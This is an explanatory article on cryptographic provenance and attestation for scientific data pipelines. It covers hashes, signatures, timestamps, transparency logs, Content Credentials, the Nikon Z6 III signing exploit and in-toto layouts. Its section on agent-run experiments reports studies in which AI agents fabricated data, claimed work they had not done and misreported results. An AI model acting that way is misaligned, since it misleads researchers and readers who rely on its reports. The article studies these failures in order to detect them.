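# Cryptographic provenance and attestation for scientific data

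## What a scientific data pipeline is and what a signature establishes

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people, programs and instruments did to them. Cryptographic provenance puts that record in a form that an outsider can check. Each file, or each step that produced a file, carries a number that only the holder of a secret key could have made, and the number stops matching if anyone alters the file afterwards. Attestation is the related practice of signing statements about a file, a step or a run. An instrument, a repository or a server signs the statement, and anyone can later confirm who signed it and that the wording is intact.

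Laboratories have long kept provenance records in bound notebooks and in the methods sections of papers, but whoever keeps these records can rewrite them. Web browsers and software distributors faced the same problem decades ago and dealt with much of it through digital signatures. Most of the tools that scientists now borrow come from that work.

A scientific data pipeline is the series of steps that turns a measurement into a published result. Consider an invented laboratory that wants to know how tightly a candidate drug binds to a protein. Its plate reader, an instrument that measures the light coming from each of 96 small wells, writes a raw file called plate.csv. Every well holds the same amount of protein and a different amount of the drug, and a well glows more brightly as more of its protein molecules take up a drug molecule. An AI agent then writes and runs a script, clean.py, which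 subtracts the background glow, discards wells with air bubbles and saves the rest as clean.csv. Another program fits a curve to the cleaned readings:

signal = S × c / (K + c)

Here c is the concentration of the drug, S is the signal when every protein molecule is bound to a drug molecule, and K is the concentration at which half of them are. A low K means tight binding. The fit returns K = 42 nM (nanomolar, billionths of a mole per litre). The laboratory deposits its files and scripts in a public repository and publishes the value.

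Readers of the paper see "42 nM" and little else. The number could have gone wrong at any of these points:

| Point in the pipeline | What could happen there |
|---|---|
| The reader writes plate.csv | Someone edits readings on the instrument's computer, or types up a file for a plate that never existed |
| The agent receives the file | A file from another plate takes its place |
| clean.py runs | The script drops good wells that spoil the curve, or fills gaps with made-up readings |
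| The model fit runs | Someone tries many fits and keeps the one that gives 42 nM |
| The laboratory deposits the files | An intruder replaces clean.csv after publication, or the authors upload a different version |
| The paper appears | Its text quotes a value from another run |

Selection is the hardest of these to detect because every remaining number is genuine. For example, a laboratory that runs ten plates and deposits only the one with the most favorable results has not altered any readings.

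### Hashes

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a number of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256, which returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. To check plate.csv, a reader computes its digest again and compares it with the recorded value. If the recorded digest begins 9f3c and the new one begins 07be, the file has changed, but the digests don't show where it changed or who changed it.

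This works only as long as nobody can construct two files with the same digest. Otherwise, a dishonest author could prepare an honest plate.csv and a doctored one with the same digest, get the honest file signed, and swap them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, put the limit of practical attacks of this kind at SHA-256 reduced to 31 of its 64 steps.

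A hash alone can't prove where a file came from, because computing one takes no secret. Suppose the repository's page offers plate.csv for download and prints the digest beside it. An intruder who gains write access can change a few readings and replace the digest with a new one, so a visitor who checks the downloaded file will find that it matches. The visitor could detect the change only with the original digest from somewhere the intruder could not reach, such as the printed paper. Even then, a match would show only that this is the file the authors had when the paper went to press, not whether its readings came from the plate reader or were invented.

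### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature adds the secret that a digest lacks. The signer first generates a pair of keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign plate.csv, software computes the file's digest and passes it and the private key to a signing algorithm, which returns the signature. To check the signature, a reader's software recomputes the file's digest with the same hash function and passes the digest, the signature and the public key to a verification algorithm, which returns yes or no. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out this procedure and approves several algorithms for it.

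RSA, the oldest of the approved algorithms, is simple enough to follow by hand with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the check passes. If someone edits the file and its digest becomes 5, the old signature fails the check, and making a new one requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in practice. Real schemes also pad the digest before the arithmetic.

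According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that the data have not changed since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret. The signer also cannot easily deny the signature later, a property called non-repudiation.

Both assurances also depend on mathematics, some of which looks weaker than it did a few months ago. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the flaw is in elliptic-curve cryptography, the basis of the approved alternatives to RSA in NIST's 2023 standard. The companies say the flaws do not affect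 NIST's post-quantum standards, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, by the newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026). Those standards, which date from August 2024, include signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. AI has also found a quantum attack on two of the standardized schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it poses no immediate danger. A laboratory that wants its signatures to hold for decades has good reason to choose a post-quantum scheme now.

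A valid signature links a file to a public key, but the key is only a long number and doesn't identify its holder. Our intruder could generate a key pair, sign the doctored plate.csv and post the matching public key under the laboratory's name. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who holds which key, signs a statement such as "this public key belongs to plate reader 2207 at this laboratory" and gives it an expiry date. The checker verifies the authority's signature on the certificate, then the plate reader's signature on the file, and then confirms that the certificate was in date and that the authority had not revoked it. The checker now relies on the authority instead of the laboratory's web page, so the authority has to check carefully who holds each key.

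### Timestamps, transparency logs and attestations

A signature carries no reliable date, since the signer can set the computer's clock to anything. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams et al., 2001) specifies a remedy that is still in use. The laboratory sends the digest of its file to a third-party time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. A checker recomputes the digest, verifies the authority's signature and reads off the time. This establishes that the file existed before that time, but not how long before.

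Timestamps also keep old signatures usable. If the plate reader's certificate expires in June 2027 and somebody checks the file in 2030, they need to know whether the plate reader signed it before the certificate expired. A timestamp on the signature shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid, and *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* (Pinkas et al., 2003) gives this as the main reason for its requirements.

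Neither a signature nor a timestamp stops the key holder from signing twice. The laboratory could sign one plate.csv on Monday and a better-looking one on Thursday, and show readers only Thursday's. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of signed statements, is meant to expose this. In outline, the laboratory submits its statement, and the log server adds it to the end of the list and returns a receipt. The server hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, which it signs and publishes. Any change to an old entry would change that final digest. A checker can confirm that an entry is in a log of a million entries by recomputing the final digest from that entry and about twenty other digests. Independent monitors keep the older final digests and test whether each new one extends the last, so they would detect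 a server that dropped Monday's entry. Sigstore, a signing service that several software registries use, runs a log of this kind. However, a log cannot list a statement that nobody submitted, so it would not reveal the nine plates that the laboratory never logged.

An attestation applies a signature to a statement about an event. One for the cleaning step might state that the program with digest 77ab read the file with digest 9f3c and wrote the file with digest c210. Software can confirm the signature and match the three digests to the deposited files, but a person has to judge whether the signer was in a position to know what happened. If the agent that ran clean.py also signed the attestation, the reader has only the agent's word. For this reason, the K-Veritas system described in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) has a separate server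 sign with a key the author never holds. The server receives only hashes, which protects unpublished data but prevents the server from checking whether the data make sense.

### Three properties and three adversaries

People often confuse three properties. Data have integrity if they have not changed since somebody signed them, authenticity if they come from the source they name, and truthfulness if they describe the world correctly. A signed plate.csv can have integrity and authenticity but lack truthfulness, for example because a student loaded the wrong protein. Every check would still pass, but 42 nM would be the binding value of a different protein.

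How much the tools help depends on who is cheating. Signatures work best against an outsider who alters files, like the intruder in the repository. The outsider lacks the private key, so readers who check the signature with the right public key can detect any change.

An author who alters results is harder to stop, because the author holds the laboratory's key and can sign a doctored clean.csv that passes both the integrity and authenticity checks. A signature helps here if it comes from something the author does not control and is made before the author could interfere. If the plate reader signs plate.csv as it writes the file, anyone can run clean.py on the signed original and check whether it produces the deposited clean.csv.

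When an author invents results, there is no original data to compare them with. A signing instrument means the fraud takes more work, because the author has to give the instrument something to measure. But a plate of dye at carefully chosen dilutions would produce a smooth binding curve with a valid signature, and no cryptographic record can establish what was in the wells.

### When an agent runs the experiment

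In a conventional laboratory, one person may run the plate and another fit the curve, and a supervisor looks at both. Each of them has some chance of noticing that the data are wrong. If an AI agent designs the experiment, runs it and writes the paper, nobody else has seen the intermediate files. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes researchers who already delegate data curation and analysis to agents, and argues that ideas are becoming easy to produce while testing them remains slow and costly. In *How AI will end science fraud*, a post on a research-integrity blog, Schneider (2026) argues that chemists who once spent hours stitching together fake spectra can now have AI tools generate convincing data, including raw files.

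An agent may also invent data without any human intending fraud. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* calls it "Sophisticated Fabrication" when an outside data source returns an error and the agent substitutes plausible synthetic data. In the binding example, the agent would request plate.csv, get an error message, and invent 96 reasonable readings.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) was the first thorough independent test of such a system. The Tokyo start-up Sakana released the AI Scientist in 2024 to generate ideas, run experiments and write papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart gave it a working program that trains a simple film-recommendation algorithm, the goal of reducing energy use, and two starting ideas. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more ideas. Five of the twelve experiments never ran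 because of coding errors. The other seven each produced a manuscript, and four of those contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. In one experiment, the system planned to test a setting at 2, 3, 4 and 5 but left it at 2 throughout, and it did not re-run the comparison method. The results showed the new method performing better, which its design made impossible. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the serious errors. The test cost $42 in model fees, about $6 a paper.

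That test used one dataset, one program template and a model that is now old, and its count does not separate mistakes from fabrications. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a later, larger test in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers at about $9 each, then compared every paper with its code and outputs. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code, which sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Reading the manuscripts alone would not have revealed this. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59).

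Instructions alone do not reliably stop agents from fabricating results. The instructions in *MLR-Bench* (2025) forbade synthetic results and fake data, yet roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks ended in fabricated or invalidated results.

The most recent large test is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents attempted each one. The agents had no time limit and were told in advance that every number had to trace to an entry in the logs. An AI judge graded each of the 135 resulting papers four times and failed 114 on integrity. Of these, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6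 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, compared with 6 for the original judge, but ranked the groups of agents in the same order.

In the same re-analysis, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 reported numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Only six of the 53 had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real outputs in the wrong place, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean, or the score of the old method under the name of the new one. In this benchmark at least, agents misplaced numbers far more often than they made them up. A simple search for whether a reported value appears anywhere in the files therefore misses most of these errors, and it accepted between 87% and 95% of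 the unsupported numbers. In the binding example, finding "42" somewhere in the agent's folder would not help, because a reader needs to know which fit produced it, and from which plate.

Some evidence points the other way. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the finished papers, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the results were negative. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft. Two studies are a small sample. The reviewers could reach their verdict only because they had the raw record of every model call and all the code the agents had committed.

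## Signing data at the instrument

As with the plate reader, the first signature should come from the instrument, because the author could alter the file before it is signed on the laboratory's server or at the repository.

Suppose the laboratory in the binding example wants to show that its wells held the right protein. It runs a sample on a gel, a thin slab of jelly through which an electric field pulls proteins, so that small ones travel further than large ones. After staining, the protein appears as a dark band at a height that depends on its size, and a gel imager photographs the result. The file would travel from the imager's sensor to the journal like this:

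1. The imager reads its sensor and writes the pixels to a file called gel.tif, together with metadata such as its serial number, the exposure time and the date.
2. Software in the imager computes the digest of the whole file and signs it with a private key that stays in the device, where users cannot see it.
3. The author crops the picture and raises the contrast for the paper, then submits the finished figure along with the untouched gel.tif and its signature.
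4. The journal's software recomputes the digest of gel.tif, finds the imager's certificate in a list of trusted certificates, and checks the signature with the public key in that certificate.
5. An editor compares gel.tif with the figure.

If the author erases an unwanted band from gel.tif before submitting it, the check in step 4 fails. If the author erases the band only from the figure, the check passes, but the editor can see the band in the original. A person still has to decide whether the differences between the two pictures matter.

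### A trust system for instruments

The procedure comes from Jones (2024), *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report funded by STM, an association of scientific publishers. Jones concluded that the technology already exists and that the harder problems are organisational.

In this design the certificate can also hold the instrument's maker, model and location, which an editor can compare with the paper. The journal has reason to ask questions if the author describes a microscope in Leeds but the certificate belongs to one in Lyon, or if the signature's date does not fit the author's account of the work.

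The journal also has to know which public key belongs to which instrument. Web browsers solve the equivalent problem with a preloaded list of certificate authorities, but journals have no such list for gel imagers. One option is a central register of instruments and their certificates. The Royal Microscopical Society already lists British microscopy facilities and their equipment, though not in a form that software can query. A central register would be independent of any manufacturer, but a single organisation would have to keep it up to date, and a successful attack on it would affect every journal.

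Jones instead recommends a network of trust stores, which are databases of certificates. Microscopy societies, universities, publishers and government agencies could each run one. Software would find the right store through the Handle system, which resolves the DOIs on scientific papers. For an invented identifier such as 10.9999/imager-12, the global registry reads the part before the slash and returns the address of the service responsible for it. That service reads the part after the slash and returns the imager's certificate. No single organisation has to hold all the certificates, and identifiers have the same format everywhere.

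The identifier would have other uses. A working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international body that develops data-sharing standards, has been designing persistent identifiers for instruments, which stay the same when web addresses change. If the same identifier led to both an instrument's description and its certificate, a funder could find the papers that came out of a microscope it had paid for. Jones also considered storing image digests on a blockchain but advised against it because blockchains slow down under heavy use and waste computing power.

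Some data would remain outside any such system, because researchers build their own instruments, read analogue dials and type numbers into spreadsheets. Older microscopes that cannot sign will stay in use for years, and journals that insisted on signatures would shut out laboratories that cannot afford new microscopes. Jones suggests a fallback in which an image repository certifies each file on upload. This is weaker than signing at the instrument, because someone could edit the image between capture and upload.

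### Cytiva's Image Integrity Checker

Cytiva, a maker of laboratory equipment, already offers a program that implements part of this design. According to its product page, the free *Image Integrity Checker* works with two of the company's gel and blot imagers, the Amersham Typhoon from version 4.0 and the ImageQuant 800 from version 2.1. (A blot is a membrane onto which researchers transfer proteins from a gel so that antibodies can mark the one they are looking for.) The program uses SHA-256 digests to check a single image or a whole folder. It separates modified files from originals and writes a report that authors can send to a journal.

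The product page mentions only the digests, and an author who doctored an image could compute a new digest for it. Jones describes a stronger system, in which Cytiva digitally signs the images and the checker includes the company's certificates. An editor can then run the checker without relying on the author or knowing anything about certificates.

Cytiva's program is proprietary and checks only Cytiva's images. Jones therefore treats it as a proof of concept and calls for open-source software that works with every maker's instruments. In March 2025 The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reported that STM was exploring a pilot of a wider system. Camera makers have gone further because they share a standard.

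### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes an open specification for signed provenance records in media files. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates to cameras, adds trusted timestamps and checks the history of images, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026).

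The public name for such a record is a Content Credential, and the technical name is a manifest. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA released in January 2026, builds a manifest from three parts:

- **Assertions** are separate statements about the file, such as the camera model, the action that produced the file, a thumbnail and the digest of the image data.
- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a digest of each.
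- **The claim signature** is the digital signature that the camera or program makes over the claim.

This structure makes any change detectable. If someone alters a pixel, the image no longer matches the digest in the assertions. If they also update that digest, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they update the claim, signature verification fails.

Each edit made in a program that supports the standard adds a manifest. Suppose the imager wrote a manifest into gel.tif and the author then crops the image in such a program. The program adds a second manifest that records the crop, refers back to the imager's manifest and contains a digest of the new pixels. It signs this manifest with its own key, and the file now carries both. A checker can compare only the newest manifest with the pixels, because the older digest was computed from the uncropped image, which is no longer in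 the file. To see exactly what the crop removed, a reader still needs the original gel.tif.

The checker must also know which signers to trust. C2PA maintains a list of approved certificate authorities, which issue certificates to hardware and software that have passed C2PA's conformance program. The program began with two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

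### The Office of Research Integrity's guidance

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, now describes Content Credentials to researchers as one available tool. Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* lists several benefits, among them a defense for honest researchers against accusations of misconduct. It explains how to switch the credentials on in Photoshop, where they are off by default, and how to add them to up to 20 photos at a time through Adobe's website. Researchers can then upload a file to a free viewer to check its credentials before submission. The guidance also lists four limits, with advice on each:

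| Limit | What goes wrong | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stripping | An online platform deletes the credentials to save space or protect privacy | Send original, full-resolution files directly to journals and repositories |
| Incomplete adoption | The instrument writes no record, or the journal cannot read one | Ask journals how they check provenance |
| Image-to-image reproduction | Someone photographs an existing image and passes off the copy as original | Treat data without credentials with suspicion, and consider combining several tools |
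| Context versus content | The record shows an edit but not the reason for it | Use the record to support expert review, not to replace it |

The Scholarly Kitchen ran into the first limit with its own post in favor of Content Credentials. The post invited readers to inspect the credentials on its opening picture, but WordPress, the blog's publishing software, had stripped them out.

The second limit is more serious for laboratories. The instructions cover only Adobe's software, so the record begins when the researcher opens the image in Photoshop or uploads it to Adobe's website. If the gel imager does not sign its files, someone could open an AI-generated gel image in Photoshop and save it with a valid credential, which would prove only that the image had passed through Photoshop.

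The guidance also covers watermarks. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in the pixels of AI-generated images. The signal survives cropping, heavy compression and screenshots, all of which remove or invalidate a Content Credential. It indicates only whether a participating AI model made the image, so an image without the signal may come from a gel imager or from a model that does not add watermarks.

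Manifests and watermarks are checked separately, so they can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model and put an invisible watermark in each one. They then signed the images with a manifest that described an ordinary edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, which the specification allows. The same image could then pass both checks, with a valid manifest and a watermark that identified it as AI-generated. A procedure that compared the two signals classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Because they signed with a certificate they had made themselves, a checker that enforces C2PA's list of trusted authorities would have flagged the signer as unknown, but it would not flag a dishonest user of approved software this way.

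### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6 III camera its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which adds Content Credentials to photographs and is meant mainly for news organisations. Within a week Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6 IIIs, had made one of them sign a picture it had not taken.

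Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one image and lets the photographer choose an existing raw file (unprocessed sensor readings) from the memory card as the first shot. As he explained in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera accepts any valid Z6 III raw file, even one from another camera. He made a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack" and photographed it with the camera that had no certificate. He then moved the memory card to the camera that had one and selected the file as the first exposure. He left the lens cap on for the second exposure, which gave a black frame.

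He had set the blending mode to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two values at each pixel. Because the other frame was black, the final image was the same as the old file he had brought in. The camera signed it, and the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, accepted it.

The camera computed a correct digest of the image it had just produced and signed it with its own key, and Nikon's certificate correctly linked that key to that camera. Horshack did not break the hash function, forge a signature or steal a key. The image had integrity, because nobody had changed it after the camera signed it, but it lacked authenticity, because the camera's software had treated a file from the memory card as though it came from the sensor. Horshack called features like this "soft targets".

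Over the following weeks he wrote a program that encodes any digital picture in Nikon's raw format and places it inside a genuine raw file from the second camera, so he no longer needed to photograph anything. He used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The colors were wrong, but only because he had not yet written a proper color conversion.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Later that month it emailed registered users to say that the credentials on their images no longer proved provenance and that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those of photographers who had used the feature honestly.

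PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that cameras could still sign images after revocation, and that checking tools still accepted them. A camera deletes its certificate only when its owner connects it to Nikon's cloud service, so a camera that stays offline can keep signing. C2PA's software includes a test for revoked certificates, but the available tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the test, his images failed. He then asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn it on for everyone, which Nikon could not do itself.

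The specification makes checking for revocation optional, for privacy reasons. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification permits only one method, in which the checking software asks an online service about a particular certificate. This reveals that someone is looking at a file from that signer. The specification forbids the older method of downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less. In April 2026 the paper reported that Adobe's checker still marked a signature from Horshack's exploit as valid, while another tool marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, two months after Nikon announced it.

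Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Nikon had still not restored its service in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The list of changes in the Z6III's October firmware, published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), includes several bug fixes but nothing about authenticity.

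### Lessons for microscopes and gel imagers

Like Nikon's multiple-exposure mode, microscope software often combines several images into one. It merges images taken in different colors, stitches neighboring tiles and averages repeated frames, sometimes from saved files. If the software signs only the final image, anyone who can insert a false file into the merge gets a genuine signature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggested that Nikon could refuse unsigned input files or stop signing multiple exposures. On microscopes, the second fix would leave many ordinary images unsigned. It would be better for a microscope to sign every frame as it leaves the sensor and refer to the signed frames in the merged image's manifest.

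A laboratory instrument controlled by an ordinary computer has a further weakness, because the computer's owner can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that signs the data. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), treats this as the central problem with signing on such machines. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does little to stop another program from using the chip to sign. The report recommends running the signing program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The connection between the sensor and that environment would still need protection, because someone could send false readings through it. Signing inside the camera unit, before the data reach the computer, would avoid much of this difficulty.

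The signature also has to cover the metadata. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro left location data outside the signed part of the file. They changed the location, and a checker displayed the false one without a warning. On a microscope, the equivalent would be a false magnification, which would change the apparent size of every cell. The researchers could also replace the trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Jones's design signs the metadata together with the pixels, so the instrument's own record of the time would be harder to alter, though only as accurate as its clock.

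Journals should use verification software that checks for revocation every time. A manufacturer may be unable to stop a compromised instrument from signing, because many laboratories may prefer to keep their instruments off the internet.

None of these measures stops someone from photographing a fake. A researcher could print an invented gel on transparent film, lay it on the imager's tray and get a valid signature, because the imager did take the picture. The Office of Research Integrity's advice to distrust data without credentials would not help, because the resulting image would have credentials.

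For press photography, heise online's column *Photo news* argues that photographing a screen does not defeat the system, because a credential can record who took a picture, when and where. If a stranger in a small German town photographed the US president on a monitor, nobody would believe the picture. That defense is much weaker in a laboratory, because the person faking the gel works there, uses the imager named in the paper and can do it on a plausible date. All the metadata would match the false account.

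According to the same column, some cameras also store focus information that indicates how far away different parts of the scene are, which could expose a photograph of a flat screen. A microscope can similarly record a sample at several depths, which a single flat print would not reproduce. This test is of little use for gels, because a real gel is nearly flat too.

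## Linking the steps of a pipeline

A signature made inside the plate reader covers plate.csv, but the laboratory publishes 42 nM, a value that a program computed two steps later from clean.csv. To trace that value back to the original readings, a reader needs a record of each step and a way to confirm that each step's output file is the same file the next step used. Scientists have had formats for such records for more than a decade, but few of the records are signed. Software distributors have a signed equivalent that works on any kind of file.

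### Descriptive records: PROV and RO-Crate

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, supplies a general vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or running program that bears some responsibility for what happened. A PROV record of the cleaning step would contain these statements:

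- clean.csv *wasGeneratedBy* the cleaning run
- the cleaning run *used* plate.csv
- clean.csv *wasDerivedFrom* plate.csv
- the cleaning run *wasAssociatedWith* the AI agent
- the AI agent *actedOnBehalfOf* the researcher who gave it the task

The derivation statement does not follow from the first two. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but nobody would normally say the picture derives from it. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation. A script could open plate.csv, ignore it and write invented readings to clean.csv. The first two statements would be true, and whoever wrote the record could still add the third, which would be false.

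RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with such descriptions. A crate is a folder containing a file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which lists the contents, their authors and how they relate to each other. *An Ecosystem of Services for FAIR Computational Workflows* (2025) describes three specialised versions, for a workflow, for its tests and for the record of a run. The format is still developing, and *Announcing RO-Crate 1.3* (Chadwick, 2026) reports small changes that mainly affect descriptions of workflows. Laboratory notebook programs such as eLabFTW export .eln files, which RO-Crate's *Electronic Lab Notebook* page describes as ZIP archives with a crate inside.

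Some platforms write the records automatically. AI4EOSC, a European service for training AI models on scientific data, assembles PROV records from information its components already expose, so researchers have no extra work. Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the records can be only as detailed as that information. The alternative, used by the yProv system, is to modify the pipeline so that each component reports what it does.

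Other records depend on what a person chooses to write. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* introduced the AI Declaration Format in April 2026 for researchers to describe how they used AI in a project. A checking tool flags a declaration that denies any use of AI but lists three models, though it would pass a false declaration that is consistent.

Unsigned records are still useful among people who trust each other. If the laboratory learns that plate reader 2207 had a failing lamp in March, it can search its records for every result that depends on plates read on it that month. The records also help colleagues repeat the analysis and find honest mistakes, such as a missing file. But they give little protection against someone who can edit them. An intruder who replaces clean.csv in the repository can also rewrite the matching entry in ro-crate-metadata.json.

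An RO-Crate can travel inside a BagIt bag, a folder layout that includes a list of every file's digest. RO-Crate's *Implementation notes* explain that this list can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, and suggest that users sign the list themselves with GPG, a general-purpose signing program. In *Use Case*, a request to the RO-Crate project, a developer of notebook software asked for a standard signature so that one program could confirm that a file came from another. Contributors proposed several methods but had not settled on one as of May 2024. The .eln format now allows a signature file beside the metadata.

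### Signed steps: in-toto

Signing every file separately is also not enough. In one attack on Linux Mint, a free operating system, intruders broke into a web server and redirected visitors to a modified copy of the installation disk. Every package on the disk had a valid signature, but nothing tied the packages to the disk as a whole. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, use this case to argue for checking the whole sequence of steps that produces a piece of software. Their system, in-toto, has two main documents:

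- **The layout** lists the expected steps, the public keys that may sign for each one, and rules about which files each step may read and write. The project's owner signs it.
- **A link** records one step that somebody carried out. It contains the command, the digests of the input files (called materials) and the output files (products), and further details such as error messages. The person or machine that performed the step signs it.

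Suppose the head of the binding laboratory writes a layout with three steps. The plate reader signs the first step. A departmental server runs clean.py at the AI agent's request and signs the second with a key that the agent can't read. Another server fits the curve and signs the third.

| Step | Who may sign | Rule for inputs | Rule for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | Plate reader 2207 | None allowed | Create plate.csv |
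| clean | Cleaning server | plate.csv must match the output of "read"; clean.py allowed | Create clean.csv |
| fit | Fitting server | clean.csv must match the output of "clean" | Create fit.json |

Each rule ends with an instruction to reject every other file. An ordinary run would produce these links, with the digests cut to four characters:

| Link | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| read | none | plate.csv 9f3c |
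| clean | plate.csv 9f3c, clean.py 77ab | clean.csv c210 |
| fit | clean.csv c210 | fit.json e85d |

A reader's software first verifies the signature on the layout and checks that the layout has not expired. It then looks for links for each step, discards any whose signature doesn't belong to an authorised key, and stops if any step has too few left. Next it compares digests between steps. The digest of plate.csv is 9f3c on both sides of the first handover, and that of clean.csv is c210 on both sides of the second, so the check passes. The layout can also list inspections, which are commands that run on the reader's own computer, for example to unpack the deposited archive and compare its contents with the links.

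Now suppose someone edits three readings in clean.csv after the cleaning server writes it and before the fitting server reads it. The edited file has the digest 4b91. The fitting server, working correctly, signs a link with 4b91 as its input and fit.json a90c as its output. All three links carry valid signatures from the right machines, but the check fails because the cleaning step's output is c210 and the fit's input is 4b91. The mismatch also shows that the problem lies between those two steps.

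The rules have gaps. The layout above accepts any file named clean.py, so an agent could change the script between plates. Adding a step in which a colleague reviews the script and signs the approved version would close that gap. According to in-toto's README, a link also omits any input that the person running the step doesn't pass to the recording tool, which is why the fitting program is missing from the table. In-toto's *Layout Creation Example* notes that a command that differs from the expected one generally causes only a warning, so the check would still pass if the layout expected clean.py to run with one threshold for bad wells and the server ran it with another.

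Layout expiry dates are awkward for science. The example layout in in-toto's documentation expires after four months, which stops an attacker from offering users an old version of the software with known flaws. But people may read a paper for decades, and the standard check would reject a genuine record in 2036 if its layout had expired in 2027. The laboratory could set a distant expiry date, or readers could check whether the layout was valid at the time of its timestamp.

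The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key signs. An intruder with the fitting server's key could forge fit.json but not a link from the plate reader. The layout can require two machines to perform the same step and report the same digests, so that the intruder would need both keys. However, an intruder with the key that signed the layout could rewrite the whole list of steps.

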